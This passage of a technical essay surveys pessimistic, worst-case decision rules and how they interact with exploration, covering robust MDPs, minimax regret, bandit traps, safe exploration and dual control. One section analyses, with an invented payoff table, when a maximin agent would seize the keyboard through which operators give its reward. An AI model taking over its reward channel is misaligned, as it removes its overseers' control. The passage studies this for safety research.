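The same argument, with the device in place of the known option, explains why a maximin agent doesn't try the job before buying the device. Buying at once is worth 60 in both worlds, and no plan earns more than that if the job is bad.

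Suppose the device may fail, leaving the pay at 2. If the agent buys it, sees 2 at the end of the first day and goes back to the known job, its total is 2 + 45 − 10 = 37. Because the set now contains a world in which the new job is bad and the device useless, a maximin agent keeps the known job and earns 50. This choice depends more on ambiguity about the device than on its unreliability. If the agent knew that the device failed with probability $f$, buying it would guarantee an average total of $60 - 23f$, which is better than 50 as long as $f$ is below about 43 percent.

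The agent will choose an intervention only if it expects the intervention to work even in the worlds that make it cautious. Adding worlds to the set can lower the worst-case result of an untested plan, but not of an option whose result is the same in every world. If a designer keeps adding worlds where interventions go wrong, the agent will eventually stick with what it knows.

The trial's cost matters less if the agent cares about its average pay per day over an unlimited future. For a world that is unknown but constant, Wang and Si (2026) prove in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* that a learning policy is worst-case optimal if, in every possible world, its total shortfall against the best policy for that world grows more slowly than time. Such policies exist if, roughly, no early mistake can trap the agent for good. The highest average pay the agent can guarantee is then the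 best average that an agent who knew the true world could earn in the least favorable one.

In the job example without the device, that figure is 5. Staying guarantees it, and so does trying the new job and returning if it is bad, so maximin now permits learning but doesn't require it. Wang and Si point out that an optimal long-run average can hide very poor early results. They therefore propose that the agent follow the best policy for the worst model, test whether the data fit that model, and start learning if they don't. Such a plan would probably leave the agent in its known job, since the pay there is the same in both worlds and can't contradict the worst model.

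### Minimax regret

A planner can be cautious without being indifferent to missed opportunities. *Minimax regret* applies the measure of regret from offline learning to whole plans, comparing each with the best that an agent who knew the world could have done. It chooses the plan whose greatest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w}\ \left[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', w) - V(\pi, w)\right].$$

Without the device, an informed agent would earn 50 if the new job is bad and 90 if it is good. The greatest regret is 40 for staying and 3 for trying the job for a day, so trying is the minimax-regret choice. (If the agent may randomise, it tries with probability 40/43, which lowers its greatest regret to about 2.8.) Over 100 days, the greatest regret grows to 400 for staying but remains 3 for trying. With the device available, trying first is again the minimax-regret choice, with a greatest regret of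 5, compared with 30 for buying at once.

One objection is that regret depends on which other plans are available. The plan of trying the job and going back if it is bad has a greatest regret of 3 without the device and 13 with it, though it earns the same either way. Adding an option can therefore reverse the ranking of two others, even if the agent would never choose the new one. Maximin over rewards doesn't have this problem.

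Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, choose minimax regret for a related reason. Their agent has to judge which of two states the world is in, using signals of unknown quality. Under maximin over rewards, the agent would ignore the signals because they are worthless in the worst case. As with the bad job, the set contains a world where ignoring the evidence is best. Minimax regret also counts the loss from ignoring good evidence. In their simplest case, the agent starts at even odds and receives one signal, which may be anything from pure noise to perfectly accurate. Its belief in the state the signal indicates rises to 3/4, halfway between the correct beliefs for pure noise (1/2) and perfect accuracy (1).

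Caution still slows learning. If the signals are informative and their quality is constant, the agent eventually learns the truth, but its error shrinks only in proportion to $e^{-C\sqrt{n}}$ after $n$ signals, for some constant $C$. The error of an agent who knew the quality would shrink exponentially in $n$. With enough data, the cautious agent always draws weaker conclusions than the evidence supports.

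However, a maximin agent doesn't always ignore data. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, compare maximin, minimax regret and expected value on an urn with an unknown share of black balls. The agent sees 50 draws, with each ball put back, then guesses the share and receives 1 minus its squared error. Ignoring the draws and guessing one half guarantees an expected payoff of 0.75. Guessing the observed share guarantees 0.995, and moving that guess a tenth of the way towards one half guarantees about 0.996, so a maximin agent prefers the adjusted guess. The draws are useful in every world in the set because they certainly come from the urn whose share the agent is guessing.

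Minimax regret leads to the same choice as maximin in this example because, as Blesch and Eisenhauer note, the best possible payoff is the same for every urn. When an informed agent would earn the same in every world, the plan with the highest minimum payoff also has the smallest maximum regret. The two rules lead to different choices about the new job because an informed agent's total payoff there depends on the world.

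### Two unknown jobs

Without the known job, the agent must choose between two unfamiliar ones, and it doesn't know which pays 9 a day and which pays 2. Staying in one job for all ten days guarantees only 20. Trying one for a day and switching if the pay is bad guarantees 2 + 81 = 83. Choosing the first day's job by coin toss raises the guarantee to an average of 86.5 in either world, provided that the jobs' pay doesn't depend on how the coin lands. A device that fixed one job's pay at 7 for a price of 10 would guarantee only 60, so a maximin agent would rather learn by trying a job.

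The proof from the previous example doesn't apply because neither job is safe and the agent needs information in every world. Grand-Clément shows that a robust planner may need memory, using the same structure in a version of the earlier two-action example where one action always works.

Changing the set while keeping the jobs the same shows how much this depends on the set. In the table, the device is available throughout, and the guarantees are averages over any coin tosses.

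| What the agent takes to be possible | Best guarantee without the device | Maximin's choice |
|---|---|---|
| One job always pays 9 and the other 2 | 86.5 | Try one, then choose |
| One job pays 9 and the other 2 each day, with constant but unknown odds of which | 55 | Buy the device (60) |
| The better job is picked afresh each day | 55 | Buy the device (60) |
| Each job's pay is picked afresh and separately each day | 20 | Buy the device (60) |

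When the better job is picked afresh each day, learning is useless. A daily coin toss still earns 5.5 on average whichever job is better, for a total of 55, while buying the device earns 60. An expected-value planner who treats each day's pick as a new fair toss gets the same figures and also buys the device, so ambiguity aversion makes no difference here. In the last row, both jobs may pay 2, so coin tosses offer no protection.

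Surprisingly, the maximin agent in the second row does not probe, even though the world is constant and the agent could learn the odds by working and keeping records. The set of possible worlds includes one where the odds are even. In that world, both jobs pay 5.5 a day on average, so records are no use, and this is the world the agent plans for. So even in a constant world, a maximin agent probes only if it can rule out worlds in which probing is pointless.

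Grand-Clément proves a general result of this kind. Suppose that nature chooses separately for each state and never changes its choices, and that the set of models is closed and convex (it contains every mixture of any two of its models). Then some policy that looks only at the current state has as good a worst case as any policy with memory. The set contains a worst model to which that policy is the best reply, so using memory couldn't improve the result there. This model plays the same part as the bad job in the earlier proof.

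A narrower set of possible worlds can also remove the reason to intervene. Suppose the original new job normally pays 9 but can drop to 2 on at most four of the ten days, the kind of limit Mannor and colleagues propose. Taking the job without the device then guarantees a total of 62, so a maximin agent doesn't buy the device. If up to five days can be bad, the guarantee falls to 55 and buying the device is again the maximin choice.

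### Least favourable priors

Maximin uses no probabilities for the possible worlds, but its choices can match those of an expected-value planner whose prior, or initial set of probabilities, is pessimistic enough. In the earlier example of a single new job with a reliable device, let $q$ be the probability that the job is bad. Trying first is then worth $90 - 35q$ on average, and buying the device at once is worth 60. The two are equal at $q = 6/7$, so an expected-value planner who puts the probability of a bad job at 6/7 or more can do no better than buy at once, as the maximin agent does.

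These are the *least favourable priors*, the ones under which even the best plan has the lowest expected value. That value is 60, the same as the maximin guarantee. The match follows from the minimax theorem of game theory:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ V(\pi, w)\ =\ \min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mu}\left[V(\pi, w)\right],$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all priors on the possible worlds. The equation holds for problems with finitely many worlds, actions and days, as long as the agent may randomise and commits to a whole plan at the start. The maximin plan is then a best plan for the least favourable prior. Bäuerle and Rieder prove a similar result for agents between the two extremes. Under mild continuity conditions, an agent with some aversion to ambiguity acts like an expected-value planner whose prior is more pessimistic than its real one.

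The converse doesn't hold, because a plan can be best for the least favourable prior without being maximin. With two unknown jobs that never change, the least favourable prior gives each an equal chance of being the good one. Starting with either job is then a best plan, with an expected value of 86.5, but it guarantees only 83. An agent can guarantee 86.5 only by tossing a coin to choose where to start. Bäuerle and Rieder also state that an optimal plan never needs to randomise, but the two jobs are a counterexample. One of their criteria averages the results over the worst share of the possible worlds, and this is the same as maximin here if the worlds are equally likely and the share is one half.

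A more pessimistic prior can make an agent probe more or less. In an example from Bäuerle and Rieder, a statistician has to decide whether a trial's chance of success is 1/3 or 2/3. She loses 1 for each observation and 10 for a wrong verdict. An expected-value planner observes once if she puts the probability that it is 1/3 between 13/30 and 17/30, and otherwise decides immediately. With a prior of 0.1, she doesn't observe. With a little ambiguity aversion ($k = 0.1$ in their formula), she acts as if her prior were 0.232 and still doesn't observe. As her aversion grows without limit, the prior she acts on moves into the range from 13/30 to 1/2, where she does observe.

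In the job example, pessimism moves probability towards a bad job, and an agent that is nearly sure the job is bad gains little by checking. The statistician has no safe verdict, so her worst prior is close to even odds, where an observation is most useful.

### Updating step by step

An agent that revises its worst case after each piece of news may abandon a plan that it was right to make. With Ellsberg's second urn and a prize worth 6 units, a bet on "black or yellow" guarantees 4 before the draw and a bet on "red or yellow" guarantees 2, so the maximin agent chooses "black or yellow". It then learns that the ball isn't yellow, and someone offers to change its bet from black to red. The agent accepts, because the chance of red is now at least 1/3, whereas the chance of black may be zero. If it would always accept this offer, it has in effect held "red or yellow" from the start, which guarantees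 only 2.

Commitment prevents this, because an agent bound to its original plan turns the offer down. For a similar reason, Che and colleagues have their agent commit to a rule before it sees any data. If nature could tailor the quality of the signals to the data that arrived, the agent's worst-case regret would be the same however many signals it received. An agent that can't commit could instead use a rectangular set, so that its choices after the news match its original plan. For this urn, the agent would have to treat 1/9 as a possible chance of red even though it knows the chance is 1/3.

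## Pessimistic agents that keep learning while they act

Some agents plan for what each trial might reveal, as in the solved models of the next section. Many programs skip this planning because it takes a lot of computation. They score each option on the data so far, take the best one, add the result to the data and repeat. A pessimistic program of this kind can settle on a poor option and never find out, even though it could collect more data. Designers have several ways to restore learning, most of which add a rule to the pessimism that gives the program a reason to learn.

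### How a pessimist gets stuck

Suppose an agent uses the offline penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ while it acts. Option A has an average reward of 0.5 over 100 trials, and option B has an average of 0.6 over 4. A scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and B scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the agent picks A. Each further trial of A shrinks A's penalty, while B's score stays at 0.1. Even if A gave no further reward, the agent would choose it another 221 times before B scored higher. If A's rewards stay around 0.5, the agent never tries B again.

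An agent that *added* the same term would score A at 0.6 and B at 1.1, and would try B. If B then did badly, its average and bonus would both fall, and the agent would go back to A. An estimate that is too low never gets corrected this way, because the agent avoids that option and so doesn't collect the data that would correct it.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound on how often this happens. In its motivating example, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products, pick one and review it. A pessimistic customer scores each product by its average minus $\sqrt{\eta/n}$, which is the penalty above when $\eta = 1$. Each product starts with $N_0$ reviews. If the products are too similar in quality for these early reviews to separate them reliably, the chance that no later customer ever picks the better one is at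 least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. A hundred times as many early reviews lowers this bound only tenfold. The result also holds when customers differ in how pessimistic they are, and when a single program applies the rule at every step.

The same bound holds for customers who trust the averages, so customers can fall into the trap without being pessimistic. Even optimists can fall in if their bonus is too small. They avoid it reliably only if $\eta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of customers. But a minority of optimists can do most of the exploring for everyone, because the others read their reviews.

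Programs that learn to control robots have a similar problem. The widely used methods SAC and TD3 each train two estimates of an action's value and use the lower one, because a single estimate tends to be too high. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019), Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues pointed out that these methods also use the lower estimate to decide what to try. If that estimate peaks at the wrong action, the program concentrates on similar actions and stops sampling the ones that would expose the mistake. They called this "pessimistic underexploration". Their method keeps the lower estimate for learning but collects data with a second policy, which favors actions with a high upper estimate and stays close to the main policy for stability.

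Later methods refine this split. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) lets designers set the level of pessimism separately for estimating values and for choosing actions. It also warns that strong optimism is risky when the size of the overestimates is unknown. *MinMaxMin Q-learning* (2024) adds a bonus wherever several value estimates disagree, whereas MOPO, which works offline, subtracts a similar measure of disagreement. MinMaxMin outperformed TD3 and two other methods on every simulated walking and running task its designers tried. The pessimism in these programs guards against overestimates, while a separate optimistic rule makes them explore.

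### A pessimist with a mentor

Optimism is a poor remedy when a single bad trial could be disastrous. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) instead keep the agent pessimistic and let it hand some decisions to a mentor, a person or program that the designers trust.

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models and a probability for each. A world-model gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history of events, so it need not be an MDP. The agent updates its probabilities for the models by Bayes' rule as it acts. At each step it ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. If four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03 and $\beta$ is 0.95, it keeps the first three. The agent follows the maximin policy for this set,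 with expected discounted reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a higher $\beta$, the agent keeps more models and is more cautious.

This uncertainty set depends on data because the probabilities change with experience. Cohen and Hutter prove that the predictions of the models in it eventually match the true world for the actions the agent takes. Those predictions may disagree forever about actions it never tries, so without further help the agent could get stuck, as the pessimist with options A and B did.

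The agent gets that help by deferring to the mentor. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates the reward $X$ the mentor would earn in that world. It compares $X$ with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best plan, and defers if $X > Y + Z$, where $Z$ is a fresh random number above zero. If $X$ is 0.7, $Y$ is 0.4 and $Z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15 percent chance of deferring. It also defers whenever $Y$ is zero.

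In this comparison, the agent judges its own plan by the worst case but judges the mentor by a model drawn from the full range of its beliefs. If it judged the mentor by the worst case too, it would have little reason to ask for help, since $Y$ is already the highest worst-case value it can find. Cohen and Hutter therefore built in a reason for the agent to learn, and they say they introduced the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration.

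They prove three guarantees. In the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's. The chance that it asks for help falls to zero. And if some event $E$ has never happened, the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause it. The chance that it ever does so is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent first gave to the true world $\mu$. The other factor, $c_E$, comes from the proof, which uses an imaginary world identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which all reward stops for good. The starting probability of this "doom" world is $c_E$ times that of the true world. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, both worlds predict the same data, so no evidence can change the ratio between them. If the doom world is in the set, any plan that would cause $E$ right away has a worst case of zero. The agent then either finds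 a better plan or defers to the mentor.

The pessimism required can be extreme. With $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, the agent needs a $\beta$ of 0.9999999 to keep the chance below 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while first, so that the agent begins with more belief in the true world. If that raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough.

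The theorem holds for good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever wedged the gate open, a sufficiently pessimistic delivery robot won't be the first to do it, however useful it might be. Once the mentor has done it and rewards have continued, the evidence rules out the doom world, and the robot may wedge the gate open too. Offline learners also tend to intervene only where the recorded behaviour did, but this agent can gain new precedents as it acts.

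The agent can still do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. However high $\beta$ is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The agent's lists must include the true world and the mentor's real policy, and actual rewards must never fall below some fixed positive amount. The list of worlds must also contain the doom version for the event in question. Even then, a mentor can cause a disaster that the agent would have avoided. The results on reward and on asking for help describe only the long run, with no limit on how long that takes, and nobody can run the exact algorithm unless the list of models is very simple.

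### When doing nothing is dangerous too

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that such an agent would not experiment with seizing its reward channel. Suppose operators rate its work by typing a number at a keyboard. Two models fit the data equally well. In one, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in the other it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by briefly taking over the keyboard to see which model is right. The pessimistic agent judges this plan by the second model, which predicts little reward because the operators would be unhappy.

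The values in this table are invented to show how the argument works and where it can fail.

| Possible world | Leave the keyboard alone | Take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is the number typed | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reward is the operators' satisfaction | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Someone is about to sabotage the keyboard | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Taking over the keyboard ends all reward | 0.6 | 0 |

If only the first two worlds are in the set, leaving the keyboard alone guarantees 0.6 and taking it over guarantees 0.1. A brief test can't raise the guarantee above 0.6, because no policy does better than that in the second world. This is the same reasoning as in the safe-option proof.

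Adding the third world reverses the choice. Leaving the keyboard alone now guarantees only 0.05, so a maximin agent takes it over. The agent leaves it alone only if $\beta$ is high enough to include the fourth row, a doom world, which lowers the guarantee for taking over to zero. If the sabotage would also end all reward, both options guarantee zero, and the agent asks the mentor. Without a mentor, maximin would rank the two options equally.

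So when passivity looks dangerous, precedent and the mentor keep the agent safe, and maximin alone doesn't generally favor inaction. Inaction can itself be unprecedented. If the agent has never waited more than a day, "waiting two days" has its own doom world, and if that world is in the set, the agent will do something else before the two days are up or defer to the mentor.

The argument about the keyboard is also weak because the first two models predict the same data only while the operators type what they really think. Every typing mistake is evidence that the number itself is what counts, so the satisfaction model could eventually drop out of the set. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, but they recommend taking the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half.

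### Learning in one world for use in another

Designers often train a program in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another, such as a real street. In online robust reinforcement learning, the agent explores the training environment, whose transition probabilities it doesn't know at first. It looks for a policy that will do well in the worst environment within a fixed distance of that one. More training reduces the agent's uncertainty about the training environment, but not about how far the real one will differ, so the designer sets that distance, or *radius*, in advance.

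ORBIT, an algorithm from He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, treats the two in opposite ways. At step $h$ of an $H$-step task, it values an action by the robust Bellman equation with a bonus added:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}^\rho(\hat P_h)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\right] + b_h(s,a),$$

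limited to the largest reward still obtainable. The minimum covers all transition probabilities within radius $\rho$ of the current estimate $\hat P_h$. The bonus $b_h$ allows for estimation error and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agent repeats the action.

Suppose the averages for options A and B in the first example are success rates, the real success rate may be up to 0.1 lower than in training, and the bonus is exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$. A scores 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5 and B scores 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the agent tries B. If B still averages 0.6 after 10,000 trials, it scores 0.51, because the bonus has shrunk to 0.01 while the deduction is still 0.1.

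In these algorithms too, designers added the reason to learn. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several agents at once and describes it as combining the pessimism that robustness needs with the optimism that exploration needs. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) presents an algorithm for problems with too many states to count separately. It replaces the bonus for each action with optimism over a set of plausible value functions, but it too keeps the radius fixed.

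A bonus can't help if the agent hardly ever reaches, in training, the states that matter later. For example, a robot may almost never encounter ice in its simulator and then encounter it daily outdoors. He et al. measure this mismatch by dividing how often the agent visits a state in the worst-case environment by how often it visits that state in training, and taking the largest value over all states. If this ratio has no upper limit, learning can become exponentially hard. Farhat et al. construct a case where the worst-case environment leads to states that the agent never reaches in training. Any algorithm can then keep losing a fixed amount per episode, however long it trains.

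It is less clear how much of this difficulty is avoidable. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) derives bounds that don't depend on the visiting ratio, using two other measures of distance between environments, chi-square and KL divergence. The average shortfall per episode falls to zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ episodes. In tests on a gambling game and a slippery grid, the paper's algorithm lost less in the worst case than ORBIT or a standard optimistic learner. But its bound on the training needed under KL divergence contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which is above $10^{86}$ for a task of only ten steps, so that bound is of little practical use.

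The radius is fixed, but the agent's choices affect how much it lowers the worst-case success rate. Under chi-square divergence, a success rate of $p$ can fall by at most $\sqrt{\sigma p(1-p)}$, where $\sigma$ is the radius. If the gate is open on half of all mornings in training and $\sigma$ is 0.04, the worst-case rate is 0.4. If the wedge always held the gate open in training, $p$ is 1 and the worst-case rate is also 1. The robust agent therefore values the wedge at 0.6 successful trips a morning, and an ordinary agent values it at 0.5, before subtracting any penalty for placing it.

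Worst-case planning gives the agent this extra reason to intervene, but the reason depends on a questionable feature of the set. Both chi-square and KL divergence rule out any transition that never happens in training, so the agent assumes a wedge that never slipped in the simulator won't slip outdoors. If the real success rate could instead be up to 0.1 lower for every action, as in the example with A and B, the wedge would be worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to the robust agent too, and the extra reason would disappear.

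### When the data arrive anyway

An agent doesn't need to explore if it learns just as much whatever it does. This is true in *Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty* (2017), by Bielecki, Chen and colleagues. Their main example is an investor who divides money between a bank account and a risky asset. The investor doesn't know the asset's average return, but sees its return every period, even without owning any of it.

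The investor keeps a confidence interval for the unknown average and plans for the worst value inside it. With $\hat\mu_t$ for the estimate after $t$ periods, $\sigma$ for the known standard deviation of returns and $q$ for a constant that sets the confidence level, the interval is

$$\left[\hat\mu_t - \frac{q\,\sigma}{\sqrt{t}},\ \ \hat\mu_t + \frac{q\,\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\right].$$

Suppose the asset has beaten the bank by 5 percent per period on average, $\sigma$ is 20 percent and the confidence level is 95 percent. After 25 periods, the lower end of the interval is about −2.8 percent, and a cautious investor who looks one period ahead buys nothing. If the average holds steady, the lower end rises above zero after 62 periods and the investor starts to buy. After 100 periods, it is about +1.1 percent. A standard robust investor, who never updates the set, might stay out of the market forever.

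Bielecki and colleagues go beyond one period. They treat the current estimate as part of the state and solve a robust Bellman equation in which the set for each period depends on that estimate. Their investor therefore plans for the fact that its knowledge will improve. But it can't speed this up, as the rule for updating the estimate $C_t$ shows:

$$C_{t+1} = R(t, C_t, Z_{t+1}).$$

Here $Z_{t+1}$ is the latest return and $R$ is a fixed formula that doesn't involve the investor's action. *Nonparametric Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty* (Bayraktar and Chen, 2022) drops the assumption that returns follow a known type of distribution, and plans against all distributions within a certain distance of the observed returns. That distance shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of observations, whatever the investor does.

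The agent does not try to learn in either model. It avoids the risky option at first because it is averse to uncertainty, then switches after seeing data that it would have received whatever it chose. The delivery robot would do the same if it could see the gate from the long route. It would take the long route until it had seen the gate open often enough, then switch. If the gate were out of sight, the set would never shrink and the robot would again be stuck on the long route.

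Shrinking the set of possible values doesn't automatically improve the worst-case guarantee. Bielecki and colleagues let nature pick a new value from the current interval every period. They conjecture that the result is still at least as good as planning against a single constant value from the original set, but they couldn't prove it.

### Widening the region known to be safe

Some agents must stay within a hard limit while seeking reward. *Safe exploration* means learning without crossing that limit. The agent tries only options that would be safe in the worst case, and uses each result to show that more options are safe.

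Suppose the delivery robot wobbles more as its load increases, and may tip over if the wobble exceeds 10 units. Its designers know that each extra kilogram adds at most 0.2 units, and that its sensor is accurate to within 1 unit. With 20 kilograms, the sensor reads 4. The true wobble is then at most 5, and another 25 kilograms can add at most 5 more, so every load up to 45 kilograms is safe. At 45 kilograms the sensor reads 6, which extends the safe range to 60. At 60 it reads 8, which extends the range to 65. The robot has more than tripled its load without risking a fall.

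A well-known method of this type is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). The agent keeps a lower (pessimistic) and an upper (optimistic) estimate for every option. It uses the pessimistic estimate to determine which options it may try. Among these, it uses the optimistic estimate to find those that might be best or might extend the safe region, then tries the one it is least certain about.

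The pessimistic half of this method only rules out actions. If heavier loads bring more reward, a robot that always takes the best load it knows to be safe will widen its known safe range as a by-product of seeking reward. But suppose the reward peaks at 30 kilograms, drops, and then reaches a higher peak at 62. A robot without the optimistic half would stay at 30, because the loads it has to test on the way to 62 bring less reward. As with ORBIT, the designers have to add a reason to explore.

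More recent methods apply the same division of labour to long tasks where the agent must also learn how its environment works. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) directs the agent towards situations where its learned model's predictions are uncertain, but allows only plans that meet the safety limit under every model that is still plausible.

Safe exploration needs at least one option known from the start to be safe, and it can't cross an unsafe range to reach safe options beyond it. If the robot wobbled dangerously between 70 and 80 kilograms but ran smoothly above 80, it would never discover the smooth range.

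An intervention can also extend the region, sometimes faster than a trial can. After the test at 60 kilograms, the robot knows that the wobble at that load is at most 9 units. A counterweight certain to reduce the wobble by 3 units at every load would lower that bound to 6 and raise the safe limit from 65 kilograms to 80. If carrying heavier loads earns enough to cover the counterweight's cost, the robot has a reason to fit it based on the worst-case limit alone, whether or not it learns anything from doing so.

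## Solved models in which the agent foresees what it will learn

An agent that plans ahead can count what an action will reveal as part of that action's value. Engineers call this *dual control* because each input both steers a system and gives information about how it works. For example, a driver who brakes for a corner in an unfamiliar van also finds out how good the brakes are. *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (Rantzer, 2025) traces the term to a 1960 paper by A. A. Feldbaum. *Sequential learning and control* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) calls the two effects "directing" and "probing" and notes that they compete.

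In recent solutions from control theory, a worst-case planner that foresees what it will learn probes in some problems but not in others. In economic models of sampling and search, the agent's choice also depends on whether it expects to stick to its plan later.

### Keeping the worst peak low

Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, solves one of the simplest possible problems of this kind exactly. Let $x_t$ be the delivery robot's distance in metres from the middle of its lane, negative if it is to the left. At each step the robot sees $x_t$ and chooses a steering correction $u_t$, and a gust $w_t$ of at most 1 metre pushes it to either side:

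$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

The constant $a$ determines how much of the present offset carries over to the next step. If it is above 1 or below −1, an offset grows unless the robot corrects it. The robot knows only that $a$ lies between $-D$ and $D$. It wants the largest offset it ever reaches, its *peak*, to be as small as possible under the worst $a$ and the worst gusts. Ho proves that the best peak it can guarantee is

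$$1 + D.$$

If the robot knew $a$, it could cancel $a\,x_t$ at every step, leaving only the latest gust, so its peak would be 1. The $D$ arises because the robot doesn't know $a$.

Two moves are enough to show that no controller can do better. Take $D = 3$. The robot starts in the middle of its lane and a gust pushes it to 1. This gives no information about $a$, because $a$ was multiplied by zero. The robot must now steer without knowing whether $a$ is 3 or −3. If it does nothing, its offset can reach 3 + 1 = 4 on one side or the other. A correction of −2 would help if $a$ were 3, but if $a$ is −3 and the next gust pushes left, the robot ends up at −6. Doing nothing is therefore the best choice, with a peak of 4.

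The optimal controller tracks which values of $a$ fit the data so far. These always form an interval, and the controller steers as if $a$ were at the midpoint. At the second step the midpoint is 0, so it does nothing. If the offset then jumps to 4, $a$ must be exactly 3, since no gust adds more than 1. From then on the robot cancels $a\,x_t$ exactly and never strays more than 1 metre. If the offset goes only to 2, $a$ must lie between 1 and 3. The robot steers as if it were 2, which is off by at most 1, so the next offset is at most 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

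The general proof relies on the same trade-off. Let $L_t$ be the length of the interval at step $t$. The midpoint is wrong by at most $L_t/2$, so the next offset is at most $L_t|x_t|/2 + 1$. A large offset magnifies that error, but it also makes the next observation more precise, narrowing $a$ to a window of width $2/|x_t|$. Ho shows that these two effects together keep $L_t|x_t|$ from ever exceeding $2D$, which gives the bound $1 + D$.

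For $D$ of 1 or more, the robot has to learn. A fixed rule such as "always steer back by $k$ times the offset" keeps the peak finite only if $k$ is within 1 of the true $a$, and no single $k$ is that close to every value from −3 to 3. But the learning is all *passive*, meaning that the controller uses what it learns from the gusts and never steers to gain information.

The result also shows how much it matters that $a$ is constant. If $a$ can change at every step, an opponent can always choose its sign to reinforce the robot's latest correction. Each offset is then at least 1 plus $D$ times the last one, so the peak is finite only if $D$ is below 1. For example, with $D = 0.5$, the best guaranteed peak is 2 if $a$ can change and 1.5 if it can't.

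### Why a probe makes the peak worse

Suppose the robot steers half a metre to one side at the start, to see what happens. A gust in the same direction takes it to 1.5. It still knows nothing about $a$, because on this move too $a$ was multiplied by zero. At the next step the worst $a$ and another gust take it to 3 × 1.5 + 1 = 5.5, compared with 4 if it had not probed. In general, a first probe of size $h$ raises the worst peak to

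$$1 + (1 + h)D.$$

The probe gives the robot a more precise reading of $a$, but the reading comes at the same time as the large offset that the robot wanted to prevent. Choosing the probe at random doesn't help either.

The table compares several strategies for $D = 3$, using Ho's results.

| Strategy | Worst peak |
|---|---|
| Steer by the midpoint, without probing | 4 |
| The same, after a first probe of 0.5 | 5.5 |
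| Test for a while, then fix an estimate of $a$ for good | at least 7 |
| Always assume that $a$ is at one end of the interval | at least 11 |

The third strategy is common in practice and can fail completely. If the robot's tests from the middle of the lane are never larger than a gust, the opponent can cancel each one with an equal gust the other way. The robot then never moves, learns nothing, and settles on an estimate that may be badly wrong. After that, its offset can grow without limit.

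The last strategy is one form of optimism. Optimistic learners usually act on the most favourable model that fits the data. But the best achievable peak is the same for every known $a$, so an optimistic robot has no reason to prefer one value to another and may settle on an extreme one.

These results assume gusts that can respond to what the robot does. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues study a system disturbed by random noise, which can't respond to a test in a way that hides its result. Their design does test the system first, with a mix of regular oscillations chosen to use as little energy as possible. The tests reduce uncertainty enough that the controller used afterwards meets its performance target with high probability.

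### When cost accumulates

Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, also plans for the worst case, but his controller does probe. It minimises the sum of the squared offsets over all time, relative to the sum of the squared gusts. Gusts may now be of any size, but larger ones count for more in the comparison. In the version with a single offset,

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t,$$

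where $a$ is either $\alpha$ or $-\alpha$ for a known number $\alpha$, and $b$ is either 1 or −1. The robot therefore doesn't know whether steering left will move it left or right.

Starting from the middle of the lane, the optimal controller keeps the total squared offset below $\gamma^2$ times the total squared gusts, where

$$\gamma = \alpha + \sqrt{1 + \alpha^2},$$

and no controller can guarantee a smaller multiple. For $\alpha = 3$, $\gamma$ is about 6.2. If the robot knew both signs, it would be 1.

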